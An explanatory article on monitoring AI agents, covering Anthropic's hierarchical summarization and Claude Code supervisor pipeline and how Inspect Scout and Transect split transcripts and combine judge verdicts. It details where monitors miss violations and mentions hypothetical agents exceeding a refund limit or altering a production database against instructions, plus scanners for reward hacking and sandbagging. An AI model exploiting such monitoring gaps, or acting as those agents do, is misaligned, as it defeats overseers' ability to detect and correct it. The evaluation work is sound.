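In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer, and it expected some kinds of misuse that it couldn't specify in advance. The usual way to monitor users is to have a classifier score each interaction separately and count how often a user breaks a rule. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic runs alongside such classifiers.

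In the first stage, a model summarises one interaction (a prompt and Claude's response). The interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It describes the user's activities, analyses possible harms, and cites representative interactions so a person can check its conclusions. It can also assign a harm level, which the monitoring team uses to choose what to review.

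This is two-stage judging with a larger unit, since each piece is a whole interaction instead of a chunk of one run. Sumers and colleagues chose it partly to catch harm that appears only across many interactions. Their example is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Suppose a user asks Claude 300 times to click a button on a web page. Any one of these requests could be an ordinary website test, so a classifier that judges them separately should pass them all, and no numerical rule for combining 300 correct passes can produce a flag. But at 300 tokens each, the summaries total only 90,000 tokens, so they fit in a single model call, which can detect that every click landed on an advert.

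This works only if the summaries mention the adverts. It also depends on how the system groups the interactions. If it groups them by account, a fraudster with 300 accounts would leave just one harmless-looking summary in each. Anthropic's separate system, Clio, looks for patterns across many users and might detect the pattern.

A written summary can also reveal harms that nobody listed. The summariser had instructions to flag obviously harmful use even if it wasn't in the specification, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the specification didn't cover.

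### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions, using both real traffic and planted attacks. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries with minor deficiencies, which they marked "Mostly" accurate or complete.

If 2% of summaries are seriously incomplete, about six of the click farm's 300 would be, and the pattern would still be obvious from the rest. But if a user has one harmful interaction among 300 harmless ones, the system has only one summary in which to record it. The chance that that summary leaves it out could also be well above 2% if harmful users disguise their requests as ordinary ones.

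Sumers and colleagues write that the second-stage summaries were "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". They measured the precision and recall of the harm labels against human judgments and used the results to improve the prompt, but didn't publish the figures. Recall would also have been hard to measure, because reviewers read the original interactions only if they agreed that the second-stage summary pointed to a violation. They would not normally have found violations that the summaries left out.

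A year later, Anthropic was using a similar tool to monitor its own staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes four stages:

1. A supervisor model, Claude Opus 4.5, runs on at least 10% of code edits and commands for most employees. It flags about 10,000 cases a week.
2. A smaller model removes common kinds of false alarm.
3. A "recursive summarization tool" analyses the remaining transcripts.
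4. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

Here the summaries come after detection, so they can help the researcher dismiss false alarms but can't recover a transcript that the supervisor passed. The computer-use system instead used its summaries for detection.

The supervisor assesses the latest action together with all the earlier ones, so a sampled check covers more than one step. Suppose it checks each action independently with a 10% probability. In the billing example, the supervisor reviews the script at step 47 if it checks any of steps 47 to 60, which has a 77% chance of happening. If the script were the final step, the chance would be 10%.

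Anthropic tested the supervisor on artificial attacks. It caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks, at least 98% in two smaller sets of simulated runs, and all five attacks edited into real runs. These figures cover only the first stage. If the filter then kept 90% of the attacks the supervisor caught and the researcher recognised 90% of those from the summaries, the whole pipeline would catch 74% of the subtle attacks that the supervisor saw. Anthropic hadn't tested the filter, and the report gives no figures for the summaries. The researcher reads only about one full transcript for every 500 flags.

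### How Inspect Scout splits a transcript

Inspect Scout, an open-source library that Meridian Labs built with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets a user write a question and have a judge answer it for thousands of transcripts. These automated checks are called scanners. Since version 0.4.20, released in March 2026, Scout has automatically split transcripts that are too long for the judge. Each segment fills at most 80% of the judge's context window, and the judge reads each one separately with the same prompt.

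The number of segments therefore depends on the judge's context window. A 150,000-token transcript is split into two segments for a model with a 128,000-token window, but fits in one for a model with a million-token window. A team that switches judges may also change how much the combination rule matters, even if it changes no settings.

Scout numbers messages continuously across segments, so a judge's citation always points to a unique message. But it doesn't carry a running memory from one segment to the next, and the default prompt for later segments doesn't repeat the user's request. Scout also removes system messages by default. These often hold the rules an agent must follow, so a judge asked whether a customer-service agent broke company policy might never see the policy.

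Both problems can be fixed. Someone using Scout can tell it to keep system messages. Meridian Labs explains that the question can also be a function of the transcript, so that function could copy the rules and all the user messages into the prompt for every segment.

### What the default rules do

Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* lists the rules for combining the segments' answers: any, mean, median, mode, maximum, minimum, union, majority, last, or a language model that reads every segment's answer and explanation. Users can also write their own rule. The default depends on the type of answer.

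The table shows the defaults for a transcript with three segments, where the judge correctly finds one serious violation, in the second.

| Answer type | Default rule | Answers for the three segments | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: "Did the agent break a rule?" | Any | No, yes, no | Yes |
| Number: compliance from 1 to 10 | Mean | 10, 1, 10 | 7 |
| One label | Majority | Compliant, violation, compliant | Compliant |
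| Several labels | Union | None, "deleted data", none | "Deleted data" |
| Structured data | Last | Compliant, violation, compliant | Compliant |
| Free text | Language model | Three written findings | Depends on the model |

The judge made no mistakes here, but the majority and last rules produce a false pass, as does the mean if the pass mark is 7 or lower. The any and union rules keep the violation, but they would also keep a mistaken flag. With free text, the second model can weigh the findings as in other two-stage designs, though it isn't given the transcript.

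For yes-or-no answers, the wording of the question affects how strict the judging is. The "any" rule returns "yes" if at least one segment gets a "yes", which is strict for "Did the agent break a rule?" but very lenient for "Was the overall task completed successfully?" Meridian Labs uses the second question in one of its examples without specifying a rule. If a failed run had five segments and the judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly seeing success in each, the run would pass 41% of the time. Scout has no built-in rule that requires a "yes" from every segment, so the simplest solution is to word questions such that "yes" means something went wrong.

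The mean causes a different problem for counts. In the earlier refund example, the agent refunds £400 in each of three chunks, against a total limit of £1,000. A scanner set up to report how much the agent refunded would return the mean by default. That is £400, which is within the limit, although the agent refunded £1,200. Scout has no built-in sum either, so the user would have to write one.

Majority breaks ties in favour of the last segment, so if a transcript has two segments and only the first contains a violation, the combined label is "compliant".

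Scout's default for structured data affects a scanner that Dubois and colleagues published as a worked example. The scanner sorts runs into categories that include partial refusal, where the agent shows some refusal but then makes real progress. They meant it to read whole transcripts, but current versions of Scout would split a transcript that is too long for a single call and keep only the last segment's category. A run in which the agent first refused and later worked hard on the task could therefore be labelled "no refusal".

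The defaults suit some questions. The last segment is a sensible place to look for the final state of a task, and a majority is reasonable for describing an agent's general style. But a team looking for rare violations should set its own rule.

### Runs with several agents

Scout can also scan each helper agent's conversation separately. It combines the segments of one conversation but doesn't combine results across conversations. An agent with three helpers can therefore produce four results, and the user has to decide what they mean for the run.

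The evidence of a violation can also be split across conversations. Suppose the user tells the main agent not to change the production database, and the main agent asks a helper to "apply the billing fix". The ban is in the main conversation and the script is in the helper's, so a judge that reads each conversation alone can miss the violation, as it can when reading separate chunks.

Transect, a package built on Scout, gives reviewers some help with this. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) apply it to a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent used 13 million tokens to write a machine-learning paper. The agent launched helpers 79 times, so the run contains 80 conversations. The any-failure rule would be a poor way to combine the verdicts on them. If each clean conversation had an independent 2% chance of being flagged by mistake, the rule would fail 80% of clean runs of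 this size.

Transect instead shows all the agents' work on one timeline. For this run, Pilditch and colleagues also wrote a scanner that used recorded file accesses to link each agent that wrote a file to the agents that later read it. The scanner found 922 links. They don't show whether an agent used what it read, but a reviewer can follow them from one conversation to another.

### Transect keeps the disagreements

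Transect's judges label what the agent was doing at each turn, using categories the evaluator writes beforehand, such as designing an experiment or debugging. The standard version gives a judge short extracts from 40 turns at a time, along with the label of the preceding phase as a minimal running memory. The extracts include tool names and up to 300 characters of the agent's message, but not a command's full text, so they would probably not show that the script at step 47 altered customers' records. They are meant to help a reviewer find the right part of the transcript.

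Transect lets a user have one model judge once, have it judge several times, or use several models. It displays the most common label for each turn and stores every vote with the name of the model that cast it. If one model did all the judging, a second check covers labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a random sample. The checker sees the earlier label, so its approval isn't independent evidence.

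When one model votes repeatedly, the report also warns the reviewer if average agreement is suspiciously low (below 80%) or suspiciously high (above 95%). It shows a red warning if the checker changes any label in the random sample, because that sample wasn't chosen for being doubtful.

In the paper-writing run, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, now reading the full text and up to three outputs on either side. All five labels matched for 81.7% of the outputs, which measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy. The judge was also the same model as the agent.

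The scanner labelled only two of the 580 outputs "hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have hypothesised little, or that the scanner may have missed it because each output could have only one main label. They had no human labels to check either explanation. Transect leaves reviewers to judge how well the agent performed, and the researchers didn't test whether the tool saves reviewers time or helps them miss less.

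### Checking scanners against people

METR runs Scout on its own evaluation platform. The sample configuration in METR's *Running Scout Scans* uses GPT-5 to check for reward hacking, sandbagging and broken test environments. Another example checks whether the agent gave up before finishing the task. If Scout splits the transcript, this is hard to judge from any segment but the last, and under the default rule one premature "yes" would decide the result. The guide covers how to run scans at scale but gives no error rates.

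UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises users to check a scanner against human labels before relying on it. One annotator is enough for an objective question, but a subjective one, such as whether an output was harmful, may need several. Dubois and colleagues add that annotators should ideally not see the scanner's answers, and that the sample should include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, to find any it wrongly passed. They also recommend repeating the check whenever the judge model changes, which matters even more for a tool that sizes segments to the model.

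Their refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples when it only had to detect whether a refusal occurred, and it chose the right one of four categories 99% of the time. These scores are excellent, but the question is fairly objective and a single researcher labeled the samples. The judge also read each transcript whole, so the scores don't show how well the scanner would work on transcripts split into chunks. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on reliability as an open question.

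Scout can compare its results with human labels during a scan. According to Meridian Labs' *Validation*, when a scanner returns several findings for a transcript, only one has to match the label. If a transcript contains deception, a scanner that reports one true case and nine false ones is therefore scored as fully correct. A team that uses the findings to locate problems should also check the cited messages.

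A team could use the same feature to measure the missing error rates. Scout lets users override the context window size, so the team could run one judge on the same labelled transcripts in one, three and ten segments, try several rules for combining the results, and count the false passes and false alarms for each setup. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Scout.
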